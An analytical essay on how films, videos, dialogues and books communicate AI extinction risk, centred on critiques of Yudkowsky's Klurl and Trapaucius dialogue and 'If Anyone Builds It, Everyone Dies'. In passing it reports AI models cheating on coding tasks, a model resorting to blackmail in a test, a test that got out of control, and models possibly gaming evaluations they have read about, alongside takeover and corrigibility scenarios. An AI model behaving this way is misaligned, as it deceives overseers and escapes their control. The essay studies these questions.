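Zvi Mowshowitz writes a newsletter about AI and thinks it could kill everyone. After the news that President Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning*, he published his notes on the film as *Mission Impossible: Dead Reckoning Part 1 AI Takeaways*. The film shows its rogue AI, the Entity, as a mass of blue tentacles (The Ringer, 2023), but Mowshowitz focuses on how the human characters behave once they know about it, and he finds much of their behavior believable.

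An early version of the Entity "got overenthusiastic" and destroyed a submarine, and hardly anyone minded. Intelligence agencies at first liked having it loose on the internet because it sometimes helped their operations. When it gets out of hand, nearly everyone who hears about it wants to control it, and for a long time only the hero, Ethan Hunt, wants to destroy it. Mowshowitz tells readers who expect humanity to unite against a dangerous AI, as in the *Terminator* films, to change their minds. He also finds it realistic that disconnecting a computer from the network doesn't protect it, since the Entity can blackmail its user.

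Hunt has to have something to chase, so the characters believe that an old copy of the Entity's code in the submarine will let its owner kill or control the Entity. Mowshowitz calls this obvious nonsense, because the Entity has since rewritten itself and taken over the internet. Hunt also has to survive, so he keeps slipping away from the Entity even though it foresees everyone's moves. Nobody suggests shutting down the internet, which would have ended the story early.

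Mowshowitz's main technical claim about the submarine is that the early Entity was displaying *instrumental convergence*, researchers' term for an AI's tendency to seek resources and resist shutdown whatever its goal. He recommends seeing the film and asks readers to consider whether their own plans for controlling AI are nearly as bad as the ones in it.

Nothing in the film shows which scenes are realistic, so Mowshowitz has to judge them by what he already believes. A sceptic could accept the careless officials but reject the machine that foresees everything. He half admits this when he asks whether it is all fictional evidence and answers, "Sort of." He says the real evidence is that the filmmakers chose to write people this way and that audiences reacted as they did. That may show what audiences find believable about governments, but not what governments would do. He also says the film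 made Biden far more worried about AI, a claim that goes well beyond the aide's remark it is based on.

One of his readers argued that the old code might be useful after all. An AI that collects paperclips would only replace itself with a new version that also wanted to collect paperclips, so its original aims should survive any amount of rewriting. If the first version would shut down on receiving a photo of a juggling octopus, so would the latest, and Hunt would need the old code to find that out. Another reader replied that the first version might shut down without valuing the shutdown, in which case a later version could drop the feature. A third view was that designers might be able to prove that such a feature would last, but that today's training methods don't guarantee it.

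This is a good discussion of a real problem, and it began with a silly plot device. But the participants already knew about the paperclip thought experiment, and at least one of them hadn't seen the film.

### Two guides to one documentary

Newcomers got more help with *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a March 2026 documentary in which the director Daniel Roher asks researchers, critics and company heads about the world his son will grow up in. Bensinger and Beckeck write in *“The AI Doc” is coming out March 26* that staff at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) generally thought the film was as valuable for alerting the public as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by MIRI's co-founder Yudkowsky and its president, Nate Soares.

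MIRI also published questions and answers for people who had just watched *The AI Doc* (2026). Experts in the film say that developers grow AI models rather than program them, and MIRI uses the example of an AI house painter to explain why this matters. Suppose you train an AI to paint your house red, and it does. It may have learned to seek your approval, to like bright colours, or to enjoy moving a brush about. You can't tell which by looking at the house, but the AI would behave differently in each case if you put it somewhere new.

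MIRI agrees with the film that AI companies do too little safety testing, but says that even excellent testing wouldn't be enough, because tests on today's systems can't reliably show what a far more capable one would do. In its last answer, MIRI calls for a long-term international ban on developing AI smarter than humans. It suggests that governments could check that others were complying by tracking the specialised hardware that advanced AI needs, which only a few companies make.

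Some of MIRI's comparisons are weaker. For example, it contrasts NASA's limit on the risk of killing the crew in a launch, 1 in 270, with a statement by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation might be between 10% and 25%. Even the lower figure is 27 times NASA's limit. But NASA can base its estimates on tests of components and records of earlier flights, whereas Amodei gave a personal judgement about something that has never happened.

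MIRI wrote both the viewer's questions and the answers, so the questions cover only what MIRI is ready to discuss. It quotes one well-known sceptic, the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who accuses alarmists of exaggerating what AI can do. But it quotes him mainly for his estimate that human-level AI will take "several years if not a decade", which MIRI considers alarmingly soon. MIRI also says that humanity could not survive superintelligence with our current understanding. A viewer wouldn't learn from these answers how many AI researchers disagree.

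The Center for Humane Technology, whose co-founders appear in the film, also offers viewers a discussion guide. Its companion page, Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc*, links to a report with seven principles and to a campaign called the Human Movement. The principles include testing products before release, making companies liable for harm, protecting meaningful work and not designing AI to seem human. They also include limits agreed between countries, but not a ban on superintelligence.

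So two people who look up the same film after seeing it could come away with different goals. One would want to stop companies from building superintelligence, and the other might mainly want to regulate chatbots like cars or medicines. Mowshowitz sent his readers to MIRI. In his *Movie Review* of the documentary, he wrote that he couldn't recall hearing the word "alignment", the usual term for making an AI's aims match what people intend.

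### Ten million views

The most popular explainers are videos. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, said in *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (2025) that it was time for the broader public to join the conversation about fast AI progress. Its new YouTube channel, AI in Context, began with a film about *AI 2027*. The second film was about Grok, Elon Musk's xAI chatbot, which had started calling itself "MechaHitler".

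Chana Messinger, who works on the videos, published the accounts at the end of 2025. 80,000 Hours had expected the first video to get 15,000 to 50,000 views.

| | *AI 2027* video | Grok video |
|---|---|---|
| Views by December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share of the video watched | 29% | 35% |
| Cost, including staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
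| Cost per hour watched | about $0.11 | about $0.40 |

By March 2026, the first video had passed 10 million views. The hours watched work out to an average of just over nine minutes per view, so many people will have missed the ending.

Messinger credits the lighting, the presenter and the storytelling, but she also says the subject probably explains much of the success. Another YouTuber's video about *AI 2027* was 8.1 times as successful as her average. The BBC also had unusual success with the scenario. BBC World Service's *AI2027* (2025) lasts eight minutes and uses AI tools to recreate scenes from it. According to the video's timestamps, Gary Marcus's criticism begins at 5:39 and lasts 74 seconds. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, then has about as long to discuss the other ending. Marcus is a real critic speaking in his own words, but viewers have already seen humanity wiped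 out by the time he appears.

Campaigners also make such videos. Rational Animations' *RA x ControlAI video* presents a timeline from today's chatbots to AI with godlike abilities. One of the studio's writers wrote the script with Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a group that wants governments to act on the risk of extinction. ControlAI commented on the drafts.

The *AI 2027* video was liked by 97.3% of those who rated it. Critics in the comments called it speculative or alarmist, disliked its treatment of the United States and China, or said that language models only predict text and could never become superintelligent. Elsewhere, a viewer complained that it left out how heavily the scenario's dates depend on its authors' guesses. Another said it left him with dread and nothing he could do about it.

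Matt Reardon objected that the video didn't make an argument, and the makers seem to have felt something similar. When 80,000 Hours released its third major video in March 2026, Messinger and the presenter, Aric Floyd, said they had been circling around their central message. This time they adapted the story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and explained the argument for fearing a loss of control. They also interviewed people with a range of views on the book and tried to make the next steps clearer. One viewer still couldn't tell why the story's AI acted as it did. Another thought the video might be too technical for the public and asked whether they had tested it on an audience.

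### What an hour of attention is worth

The low cost of an hour of viewing matters only if the videos do some good. Messinger guesses that an hour spent on a video is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. At 11 cents per hour of viewing, the equivalent of an hour's reading would cost between 33 cents and $33. She says even the high figure compares well with the organisation's other work, but she has no good data on who watches the videos or whether viewers act differently afterwards. When a reader who evaluates animal charities asked what the videos were meant to achieve, she replied that the team had no final measure yet and didn't know how much impact it was having.

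Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch tried to compare the value of different AI safety channels in 2025. As *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* explains, they multiplied the time people spent watching by three quality factors. *Audience* is how much it matters that these particular people watch, *fidelity* is how well the message gets across, and *alignment* is how closely it matches the message that the person doing the rating wants to spread. Dividing by cost gives the value per dollar:

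value per dollar = minutes watched × audience × fidelity × alignment ÷ cost

Without the quality factors, Messinger's figures for the *AI 2027* video come to 525 minutes of viewing per dollar (84 million minutes for $160,000). A 30-second Super Bowl advertisement that costs $8 million and reaches 120 million people gets 7.5 minutes per dollar, so the video got about 70 times as much viewing time for the money.

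The quality factors are much less solid. One video maker disputed his YouTube channel's scores and recalculated them. He got a combined factor of 2.7 instead of the study's 0.2, which made the channel's estimated value more than 13 times as high for the same viewing time. To help judge audiences, Abramovitch had asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched. He met nearly all of them at Mox, a San Francisco workspace, or at a regular social evening. That is a reasonable way to find out who influences people in AI safety, but it is very weak evidence about the general public.

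*Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* also argues that minutes watched are the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. But minutes are easy to count, and they already affect how people spend money. Mox has cited about 120 viewer minutes per dollar to justify a paid three-month fellowship for 20 people who make videos, podcasts and other material about AI safety.

### The charge of fan fiction

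The best-known sceptical explainers are Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Their podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, is named after *Mystery Science Theater 3000*, a television series whose characters make fun of bad films while watching them. On its DAIR page, they promise to separate fact from fiction and "science from bloviation". The mockery is deliberate, as the title of 404 Media's *Ridicule as Praxis with Emily Bender and Alex Hanna* suggests.

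Online communities critique optimists' stories as well as frightening ones. Hanna and Bender (2025) discussed how science fiction has influenced people who promote AI. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026), they and a guest went through a video of a panel Senator Bernie Sanders had hosted on the existential threat of AI.

Within weeks of the publication of *AI 2027*, Bender and Hanna (2025), in *AGI*, called it an elaborate science fiction scenario that rests on "TESCREAL nonsense" and hostility to China. TESCREAL is a critics' acronym for seven related movements, including transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism. Like Mowshowitz, they separate what is real in a story from what is there for the plot, but they count superintelligence itself as a plot device.

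Emily Bender (2025) compares *AI 2027* to fan fiction in *AI Doomerist Fandoms and Why We Call it Fan Fiction*. Fan fiction writers borrow a world and characters that somebody else invented. They can leave much of that world unexplained because their readers already know and love it, but few other people will be interested. Bender says the world of *AI 2027* comes from Bostrom and like-minded writers, and that the story holds together only for readers who already know that world's logic.

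She used to call it "bad" fan fiction but withdrew the word "bad", partly because she isn't a fan and can't judge its quality by fans' standards. She now calls it dishonest or disguised fan fiction, because a polished website meant to influence policymakers presents it as original and as non-fiction.

The success of the videos counts against part of this. Millions of people who had probably never read Bostrom watched some of the *AI 2027* story, and Vice President Vance read the original. But people can follow a story without accepting its premise. The commenters who said that language models only predict text had understood the story well enough to reject it.

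The word "dishonest" is harder to defend. Bender herself says the authors are so deep in their fandom that they probably don't see the scenario as fan fiction, which would make them mistaken rather than dishonest. They also published their calculations for others to check, and an idea isn't false just because it came from Bostrom. But Bender's criticism does apply to readers who find the scenario convincing only because they recognize its events from similar stories.

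An essay on LessWrong also describes *AI 2027* as science fiction, largely as praise. It places the scenario in the strictest kind of science fiction, which takes one premise literally and works out the consequences. It likens Agent-4 to the treacherous adviser in older tales, whose king discovers too late who is in charge. It compares the safe superintelligence in the slowdown ending to a genie that stays in its bottle and grants unlimited wishes.

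The essay then discusses the genie's purpose in the story. If nobody can make a superintelligence safe, people either build one and die or don't build one, and neither makes much of a story. There was therefore a dramatic reason to assume that a superintelligence can be made safe. Bender and the essay both use genre to identify an assumption that the story depends on. She doubts that superintelligence is coming, while the essay questions whether anyone could control it if it came.

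### Does fiction bring in anyone new?

People in AI safety disagree about whether writing stories is worth their time. Those in favour can point to colleagues who say a story brought them into the field. The usual example is *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's long and very popular fan fiction, in which Harry approaches magic as a scientist would. At a 2014 reunion of rationality workshop alumni, a group looking for questions that would divide the participants in half first succeeded by asking whether they were there because of that book.

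This is decent evidence that fiction can recruit people, and it counts somewhat against the view that fan fiction reaches only existing fans. But everyone at the reunion had already joined, so it can't show how many readers lost interest or were put off. Some of those who came might also have found the community without Harry Potter. Accounts from readers who credit a novel about AI with alerting them to the danger have the same limits.

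Stories also give people a shared vocabulary. Mowshowitz's readers could discuss whether an AI's aims survive rewriting because they all knew what a paperclip collector was. A newcomer would have had to learn about the paperclips before they could follow the discussion of the octopus.

Yudkowsky's more recent fiction includes a very long dialogue between two alien machines. One LessWrong reader enjoyed it but doubted that there were many people left who didn't already agree and could be convinced by something so long. This is only one person's impression, but it is plausible because LessWrong readers have usually met the arguments before.

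The videos show that a story can reach a wider public. 80,000 Hours first announced the *AI 2027* video to its newsletter's 500,000 subscribers. Later, as YouTube showed it to strangers, a larger share of the people who saw the link clicked on it. Messinger takes this as a sign that the newcomers liked it even more. But her team was also changing the title and thumbnail to attract more clicks, and those changes may have contributed as much to the rise.

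A video may also move people who already know the argument. A LessWrong reader, commenting on Chana Messinger and Aric Floyd's *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, said the video was more emotional than reading *AI 2027*. To find out whether such feelings last, 80,000 Hours could randomly assign newcomers to watch the video, read a plain summary or do neither, then ask them a month later what they believed and what they had done about it.

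Others in the community think the problem is the kind of story people tell. They want more stories in which AI goes well, with diseases cured and a tutor for every child, to give people something to work towards. "AI 2040: Plan A" is partly an answer to this, although Kokotajlo also discusses disastrous alternatives to the plan in the interview with Rodriguez and Cox's programme.

The evidence for hopeful stories comes mostly from other subjects. Research on climate change suggests that constant talk of disaster can make people feel guilty and stop listening. A 2012 review of health campaigns found that messages about the benefits of a healthy habit encouraged it more than messages about the harm of an unhealthy one. But those campaigns asked people to do things within their own power, such as quitting smoking, while someone who reads a hopeful story about an AI treaty can do little more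 than write to a politician.

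## How a written dialogue can make one argument look like two

In October 2025, Yudkowsky posted "On Fleshling Safety: A Debate by Klurl and Trapaucius", a dialogue of about 23,000 words in which two alien machines argue about whether humans are dangerous. One LessWrong reader doubted it would convert anybody. The machines disagree about nearly everything, but Yudkowsky wrote both parts. He asks readers to treat the piece as nonfiction in a fictional frame, so it is fair to judge it by its arguments.

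It can be fair for an author to write both sides of a dialogue. Philosophers have done so since Plato because an idea is easier to follow when somebody objects to it. But readers can mistake the objector's defeat for evidence, even though the author decided in advance who would lose.

### Klurl and Trapaucius

In the story, Klurl and Trapaucius build space stations. Long ago, Trapaucius put a simple self-copying chemical on an empty planet to see what would evolve. On his last visit, 20,000 years before the story begins, he found humans, or "fleshlings," who sharpened rocks and hunted with bows. Trapaucius thinks they are a curiosity, but Klurl wants to check on them at once.

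On the way, they argue about whether fleshlings could have built nuclear weapons by now. Trapaucius is sure they couldn't, because they can't multiply large numbers in their heads, they die before they can learn enough, and their brains run ten million times slower than a machine's. Klurl complains that Trapaucius stops thinking whenever he finds an obstacle and never asks how a clever fleshling would get round it. Fleshlings who can't turn a centrifuge by hand could build an engine to do it, and they could specialise instead of each learning every trade.

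Their longer argument is about obedience. Machines design their children to be "korrigible", a word Yudkowsky adapted from *corrigible*, which AI safety researchers use for a system that lets people correct it or switch it off. Trapaucius expects fleshlings to be korrigible too. He has seen their children listen to their parents, and natural selection would tend to favour this, since a child who ignores warnings may walk off a cliff. He regards himself as everyone's first parent, so he expects fleshlings to change their values when he tells them to and to hand over their precious metals, at first half and later all of them.

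Klurl agrees that natural selection favours children who listen. But he says many motives could produce that behaviour, such as love, imitation and respect, and that these needn't make anyone obey a strange machine in a spaceship.

The humans in the story stand for AI systems, and natural selection stands for training. Trapaucius resembles a developer who sees a chatbot follow instructions, remembers training it to do so, and concludes that it will still obey when it is far more powerful.

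When the machines arrive, they find thousands of nuclear warheads. Trapaucius considers this a minor setback because the warheads can't take his ship by surprise. They also find religions, and he takes people's devotion to a creator as proof that he was right. To make sure, the machines abduct a woman called Karissa Sivar and try to build a lie detector by ordering her to answer some sums correctly and others incorrectly. She guesses what they are doing, so whenever they order her to lie, she tenses her muscles and answers in a slightly higher pitch. This teaches them to look for signs she can leave out later. The trick works, and Trapaucius believes her.

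The machines leave humanity a store of alien knowledge and go home. Humans use it to build AI. Just before one of their systems becomes a superintelligence, a device inside a mountain explodes and boils the oceans. Trapaucius had unknowingly put the device there billions of years earlier, because every machine carries hidden circuitry that prevents rival superintelligences. He comes back for his metals and finds ash.

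Klurl is right about the fleshlings in nearly every respect, but the ending reveals that his precautions were unnecessary because a hidden device had protected the machines all along. One reader pointed out that Trapaucius was therefore correct in his most complacent argument, that the galaxy is generally a safe place, and for a systematic reason neither character knew.

Klurl's best argument is that korrigibility's chances depend on how many rival motives there are, as well as on how strongly natural selection favours it over each one. Suppose natural selection favours korrigibility ten to one over any other single motive that would keep children alive. If there are 1,000 such motives, korrigibility has 10 chances in 1,010, or about 1%. If there were only ten rivals and natural selection favoured korrigibility by a trillion to one, it would be almost certain. So a developer who shows that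 training favours obedience still has to show that it does so strongly enough to outweigh all the alternatives together.

He also has a good example from biology. Some people expected natural selection to make predators limit their own breeding so that they wouldn't run out of prey, because a sensible designer would do it that way. But when experimenters selected whole groups for slow growth, some individuals ate the young of others. Yudkowsky based this example on real experiments with flour beetles. These arguments would be just as good in an ordinary essay.

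### The numberonica

The reader who objected most forcefully, Veedrac, replied with a parody. In it, Oneicus and Twoicus are waiting for a device called the numberonica to display a random number. Twoicus worries that it will be 8,888,888,888. Oneicus says this is very unlikely, which is true, but he gives worse and worse reasons and ends up insisting that the number will be 147. The numberonica displays 8,888,888,888. Oneicus asks Twoicus how he knew, and Twoicus says that he has already refuted the arguments against it.

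If every ten-digit number is equally likely, the chance of getting that particular number is about one in ten billion. Twoicus had no reason to expect it, and refuting Oneicus's bad reasons didn't give him a good one. Veedrac thinks Klurl wins in much the same way, because Yudkowsky chose a planet where Klurl's worries came true.

Several things go conveniently for Klurl. He worries about creatures that sharpen rocks, but not about spiders that weave webs or beavers that build dams. The machines happen to abduct a woman who has spent years imagining how to fool captors who can read her mind. They also happen to arrive when humans have nuclear weapons, which has been true for about 80 of the 20,000 years since Trapaucius's last visit, or 0.4% of the time.

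Veedrac calls this generalising from fictional evidence, a mistake Yudkowsky had warned against in 2007. Another reader defended the story, arguing that Klurl doesn't predict nuclear weapons and only denies that Trapaucius can rule them out. After the weapons arrive, Klurl says, "It is sometimes possible to do better merely by saying 'I don't know'". On this reading, Yudkowsky used real examples because readers already know they are possible. If the machines had found technology from *Star Trek*, readers could have objected that it might not be possible.

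This defence works for most of the dialogue. One counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something can't happen, and humans are a real counterexample to several of Trapaucius's claims. The defence also explains Klurl's hurry. His kind live for billions of years, and someone who takes a 1% risk of death a hundred times has only a 37% chance of surviving them all. So he can sensibly pay for shields against something he thinks unlikely.

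However, the defence also limits what the story can prove. Someone who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 5% could agree that we can't rule out disobedience. Yudkowsky believes that a superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, and Veedrac notes that he has ridiculed people who worry about AI because of a tiny chance of doom. Showing that Trapaucius is overconfident only shows that catastrophe is possible. Klurl's calculation would show that it is almost certain if its numbers were right, but he made them up.

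The same defender proposed judging a story by whether its outcome is representative. If a man in a story prays and then wins the lottery, the story is an unfair argument for prayer, because most people who pray for a win don't get one. If a woman fails to build a table, takes a woodworking class and then succeeds, the story is fair, because such classes usually help.

That rule is sensible, but readers can apply it only if they know how often such things happen, which they can't learn from a story. People have plenty of experience with lotteries and woodworking, but nobody has experience training a superintelligence. Readers will therefore find Yudkowsky's outcome representative or rigged depending on whether they already agree with him.

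### The argument Trapaucius never makes

Another reader made an objection that matters more for the debate about AI. Trapaucius thinks korrigibility is the natural way for any mind to think, but people who are optimistic about today's language models generally make a different argument. They say that a model learns what it means to follow instructions from the enormous amount of human writing in its first stage of training, so later training only has to pick out this behaviour and reinforce it. They expect the result to be good enough to help people through the arrival of more powerful AI, but not perfect.

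*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* gives a reason to think this might work. Models have to understand human concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early in their development, which makes those concepts more likely to shape what they aim for. The essay acknowledges that a model could understand honesty without caring about it, but lists this early understanding as one of many notable differences between AI training and natural selection.

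Trapaucius couldn't have used this argument even if he had been much cleverer. Humans evolved without reading anything written by machines, so the story's premise rules out the optimists' main evidence. Yudkowsky would have had to change the story's setting to let him make the argument.

In a comment, Yudkowsky said he had in mind some effective altruists who still argue that training gives an AI a reason to have the motives its makers want, and that training doesn't pick a mind at random. Trapaucius says both things, so he isn't wholly invented. Yudkowsky doubted that he could change the minds of the main proponents, but hoped to reach the people they "propagandize". Those people will sooner or later meet someone who makes the argument about human writing, and Klurl hasn't told them how to answer it.

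The scenes with Karissa are closer to real AI. She fools the lie detector partly because she has read about how researchers test language models. Language models also train on text that describes those tests, which is a good reason to distrust some of the tests. This reason doesn't depend on evolution or on Trapaucius being a fool.

### What a defeat is worth

An opponent's defeat is evidence for a thesis only if the opponent would have been less likely to lose if the thesis were false. Suppose, for example, that a reader initially gives the thesis a 50% chance of being true.

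A weak opponent argues badly whether or not the thesis is true. If he loses 99% of debates about true theses and 95% of debates about false ones, then in 100 debates of each kind he loses 99 and 95. The thesis is true in 99 of those 194 defeats, or 51%, so seeing him lose moves a reader who began at 50% confidence only to 51%.

Now suppose the other side chooses its own speaker, who loses with probability 0.6 if the thesis is true and 0.2 if it is false. In 100 debates about true theses she loses 60, and in 100 about false theses she loses 20. Since 60 of her 80 defeats concern a true thesis, a reader who sees her lose should be 75% confident that the thesis is true.

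| Opponent | Loses if thesis is true | Loses if thesis is false | Belief after a defeat | Belief if opponent doesn't lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 99% | 95% | 51% | 17% |
| Chosen by the other side | 60% | 20% | 75% | 33% |
| Written to lose | 100% | 100% | 50% | Never happens |

Twenty-seven independent victories over weak opponents would move a reader as far as one victory over the better speaker. Klurl wins far more than 27 exchanges, but these wins aren't independent, because Yudkowsky wrote every exchange and had Trapaucius lose them all. The reader should therefore ignore who wins and judge Klurl's arguments on their merits.

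### Why answering an opponent persuades

Researchers who study persuasion compare one-sided messages with two-sided messages, which also mention opposing arguments. In a 1991 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of earlier experiments, Mike Allen found that two-sided messages were more persuasive than one-sided messages if they answered the opposing arguments, and less persuasive if they only mentioned them. Daniel O'Keefe found the same overall pattern in a larger meta-analysis in 1999, although mentioning a drawback without answering it did not make advertisements less persuasive. The average differences were small.

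O'Keefe also found that people thought a message more credible if it answered objections. If a speaker never mentions an objection you have thought of, you may suspect that they have no answer to it. A speaker who brings it up first seems honest and well informed. But these results only compare answering objections with not answering them, so they give a writer no reason to choose difficult objections over easy ones.

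A weak objection may even help the writer. In the early 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire gave people weak attacks on beliefs they had always taken for granted, such as the value of brushing their teeth, and then refuted the attacks. They were better at resisting a stronger attack later. McGuire compared this to vaccination. If it also works for AI, readers who have watched Trapaucius lose may dismiss a real optimist who sounds a little like him. Whether it does is very uncertain, because people have heard many more arguments about AI than about brushing their teeth.

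### Aliens and Mink

Yudkowsky and Soares had used similar devices a month earlier in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the chapter on why an AI would end up with aims its makers didn't intend, two aliens look down at Earth and talk about its inhabitants. The chapter also includes short stories about Mink, an AI that a fictional company called Galvanic trains to please its users. Each story describes a different way Mink's wants could diverge from what the company intended.

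In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say the alien dialogue runs to about 800 words and the Mink story to more than 1,400, while the chapter contains "effectively zero" empirical research on its main claim. They also say that nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is a story, and that one of the book's three parts is entirely about a fictional AI called Sable. The three have an interest in the book being wrong, because they founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work with AI, but that doesn't make their complaint less reasonable.

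Much of the book's evidence is in an online appendix, which lists six kinds of real behaviour, including models that cheated on coding tasks, a model that resorted to blackmail in a test, and Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that all of these are human faults, not alien ones, and point out that Hitler was a person. That is a fair objection to the claim that AI minds are alien, but it isn't very reassuring because, as one reader answered, a human who became superintelligent could also be disastrous for everyone else.

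Defenders of the book also said that the argument has to rest on logic, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until AI is very capable. When researchers produce it in an experiment, they said, critics call the experiment artificial. Another defender answered the charge of unfalsifiability with a parable about a dog and a fire. In the parable, people who fear for the dog have made plenty of testable predictions that distinguish their view from that of people who said the fire would go out. Someone else expects the fire to grow but somehow spare the dog, and neither side of that disagreement can be tested yet.

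The parable would be fair if both sides expected the same events until superintelligence arrives, but Barnett and colleagues expect something different. They think developers will keep making AI safer by releasing it, noticing problems and fixing them, as they say happened between GPT-1 and GPT-5. People can check this prediction with each new model. The Hugging Face break-in, eight months after the essay, counts somewhat against their prediction because the test got out of control, though people noticed and stopped it. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that people can learn little from such checks about the first system too powerful to correct.

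Barnett and colleagues also use invented examples. If a coworker brings in homemade cookies, they could be poisoned, and someone could imagine any number of sinister motives, but nobody believes this without specific evidence. The example shows that counting possible motives isn't enough, which is also a good reply to Klurl, but it works because we know a lot about coworkers.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare slow progress in AI to raising unfriendly dragons, which will roast their owners once grown, however long that takes. Barnett and colleagues object that nobody knows how dragons would turn out, because they don't exist. A parable can show that a conclusion doesn't follow, as the one about cookies does, but it can't show how likely an outcome is, so both Mink and the dragons leave that question open.

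The alien dialogue has the same gap as the one about Klurl. Its comparison with evolution is the step critics dispute most. Barnett and colleagues think AI training is more like raising a child, because natural selection can change only an animal's genes, whereas training adjusts every connection in the network directly. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has suggested comparing it to breeding animals. He thinks that if careful breeders had selected humans for friendliness and obedience, humans would plausibly stay that way until they became far more capable than they are now. One reader of the book complained that they still didn't know how MIRI answers this. The chapter would have been better if one of the aliens had raised it.

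In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a critic on LessWrong reprinted Barnett and colleagues' essay with comments inserted. The critic still gets the last word on each point, but the opponents' arguments appear in their own words.

### Simplicio and his successors

In Galileo's *Dialogue Concerning the Two Chief World Systems* (1632), Salviati argues that the Earth moves round the Sun, and Simplicio defends the old view that it stands still. Simplicio's name recalls the ancient philosopher Simplicius, but it also suggests a simpleton. Near the end, Simplicio presents a favourite argument of Pope Urban VIII, that God could cause the tides in ways we can't imagine. This probably counted against Galileo at his trial the following year.

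Salviati was right that the Earth moves, but one of his main reasons was wrong. He says its motion causes the tides by making the seas slosh about, but the pull of the Moon and the Sun causes them. The title also leaves out the strongest rival, Tycho Brahe's system, in which the other planets go round the Sun while the Sun goes round the Earth. This fitted Galileo's observations of Venus as well as Copernicus's system did. The dialogue was therefore unfair, even though its conclusion was true, because a reader in 1632 could have agreed that Simplicio lost without ever hearing the best case for a stationary Earth.

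David Hume worried about this problem while writing his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, published in 1779. In a 1751 letter to his friend Gilbert Elliot, he said that the best way to write a dialogue would be for two people who disagreed to take a part each, which would avoid the common mistake of "putting nothing but Nonsense into the Mouth of the Adversary". He also asked Elliot to help him strengthen the part of Cleanthes, who argues that the order in nature points to a designer. Philo, the sceptic, gets many of the best arguments, but the narrator says at the end that Cleanthes came closer to the truth. Most scholars think Philo speaks for Hume, but they still argue about it, whereas Yudkowsky clearly agrees with Klurl.

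Zack Davis has written several dialogues about AI between the optimist Simplicia and the pessimist Doomimir. Simplicia's name recalls Simplicio, who loses the argument in Galileo's dialogue, but in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* she is well informed. Doomimir tells her that predicting what drunk people will say doesn't make you drunk, so an AI that predicts what nice people will say needn't be nice. She replies by citing an experiment in which researchers trained a small network on some sums in clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. The network learned a general method that also worked on sums it hadn't seen.

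Her example is a serious answer to Klurl's counting argument. Far more functions fit the training sums but get other sums wrong than get every sum right. Going by counting alone, we would expect the network to fail on new sums, but it succeeded. Doomimir replies that arithmetic, unlike goodness, has one consistent solution. He also says that a con man who repays $5 may be doing it to win your trust, so the repayment doesn't show that you can trust him with more.

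After that, both characters make good points. Simplicia describes a game-playing program that trained on levels with a coin at the right edge and kept heading right when the coin was elsewhere. Moving the coin in a small share of training games fixed the problem. Doomimir asks whether she could have predicted that failure, as she would need to with a very powerful system.

She then points out that a network can learn to read handwritten digits even when it sees twenty random labels for every correct one. She asks why mistakes by the people who rate an AI's answers should lead to death instead of slightly worse results. But her example works only if the correct label is still more common than any single wrong one, and it won't be if raters regularly prefer flattery to honesty.

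When Simplicia asks for evidence that training an AI to be good will fail, Doomimir says he has some, but then the doorbell rings and the curtain falls. The interruption is a joke that sets up a sequel, but it also shows that Davis controls the outcome as completely as Galileo did. Davis chose to give each speaker arguments that the other finds difficult.

In September 2021, Yudkowsky debated the danger in writing with a real opponent, Richard Ngo, a less pessimistic AI researcher. Their exchange is much harder to read than any of these dialogues. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, commented that it branched in so many directions that someone would have to distil it. But Ngo could object to the way Yudkowsky understood him, which a fictional character like Trapaucius can't do to his author. During a discussion of whether theories need to make predictions in advance,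 Ngo asked Yudkowsky to "assume I'm at least making a more interesting error than that".

Tallinn also wanted Yudkowsky and Ngo to debate how an AI might go from plotting openly to hiding its plans. Yudkowsky answered that they could do so only if Ngo disagreed with him about it. An author who invents an opponent doesn't have this limit and can make the opponent disagree about anything. Ngo also took AI catastrophe seriously, so even in this exchange nobody spoke for people who think superintelligence is a fantasy.

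### Tests of a fair dialogue

A writer can argue one side without presenting it as a debate. In 2016, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski gave a talk called "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People", in which he openly tried to talk his audience out of worrying. He argued, for example, that Stephen Hawking, for all his intelligence, would have had trouble getting an unwilling cat into a carrier. He summarised Bostrom's case before attacking it, but he didn't invent a character to defend it and lose the argument.

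A reader who disliked the talk asked whether Cegłowski would have given it in the same form if Bostrom had been in the audience with an hour to prepare a reply. The reader also cited Yudkowsky's rule that a critique is probably bad if its author doesn't expect to lose anything by failing to answer the other side well. This is an equally good test of Cegłowski's talk and Yudkowsky's dialogue.

The most useful test is whether opponents would accept the lines the author gives them. In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a strict version, the ideological Turing test. You pass if you can state your opponents' view so well that judges can't tell you from someone who holds it. Trapaucius would probably fail, since readers who know the optimists' arguments say he leaves out the main one, but Simplicia would do much better.

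It also helps to imagine an ending in which the machines arrive and find people still hunting with bows. Klurl's calculation and his example from biology would be just as good, but he would look like a nervous passenger who had wasted his own money on shields. Any argument that seems weaker with this ending was persuasive because of the plot.

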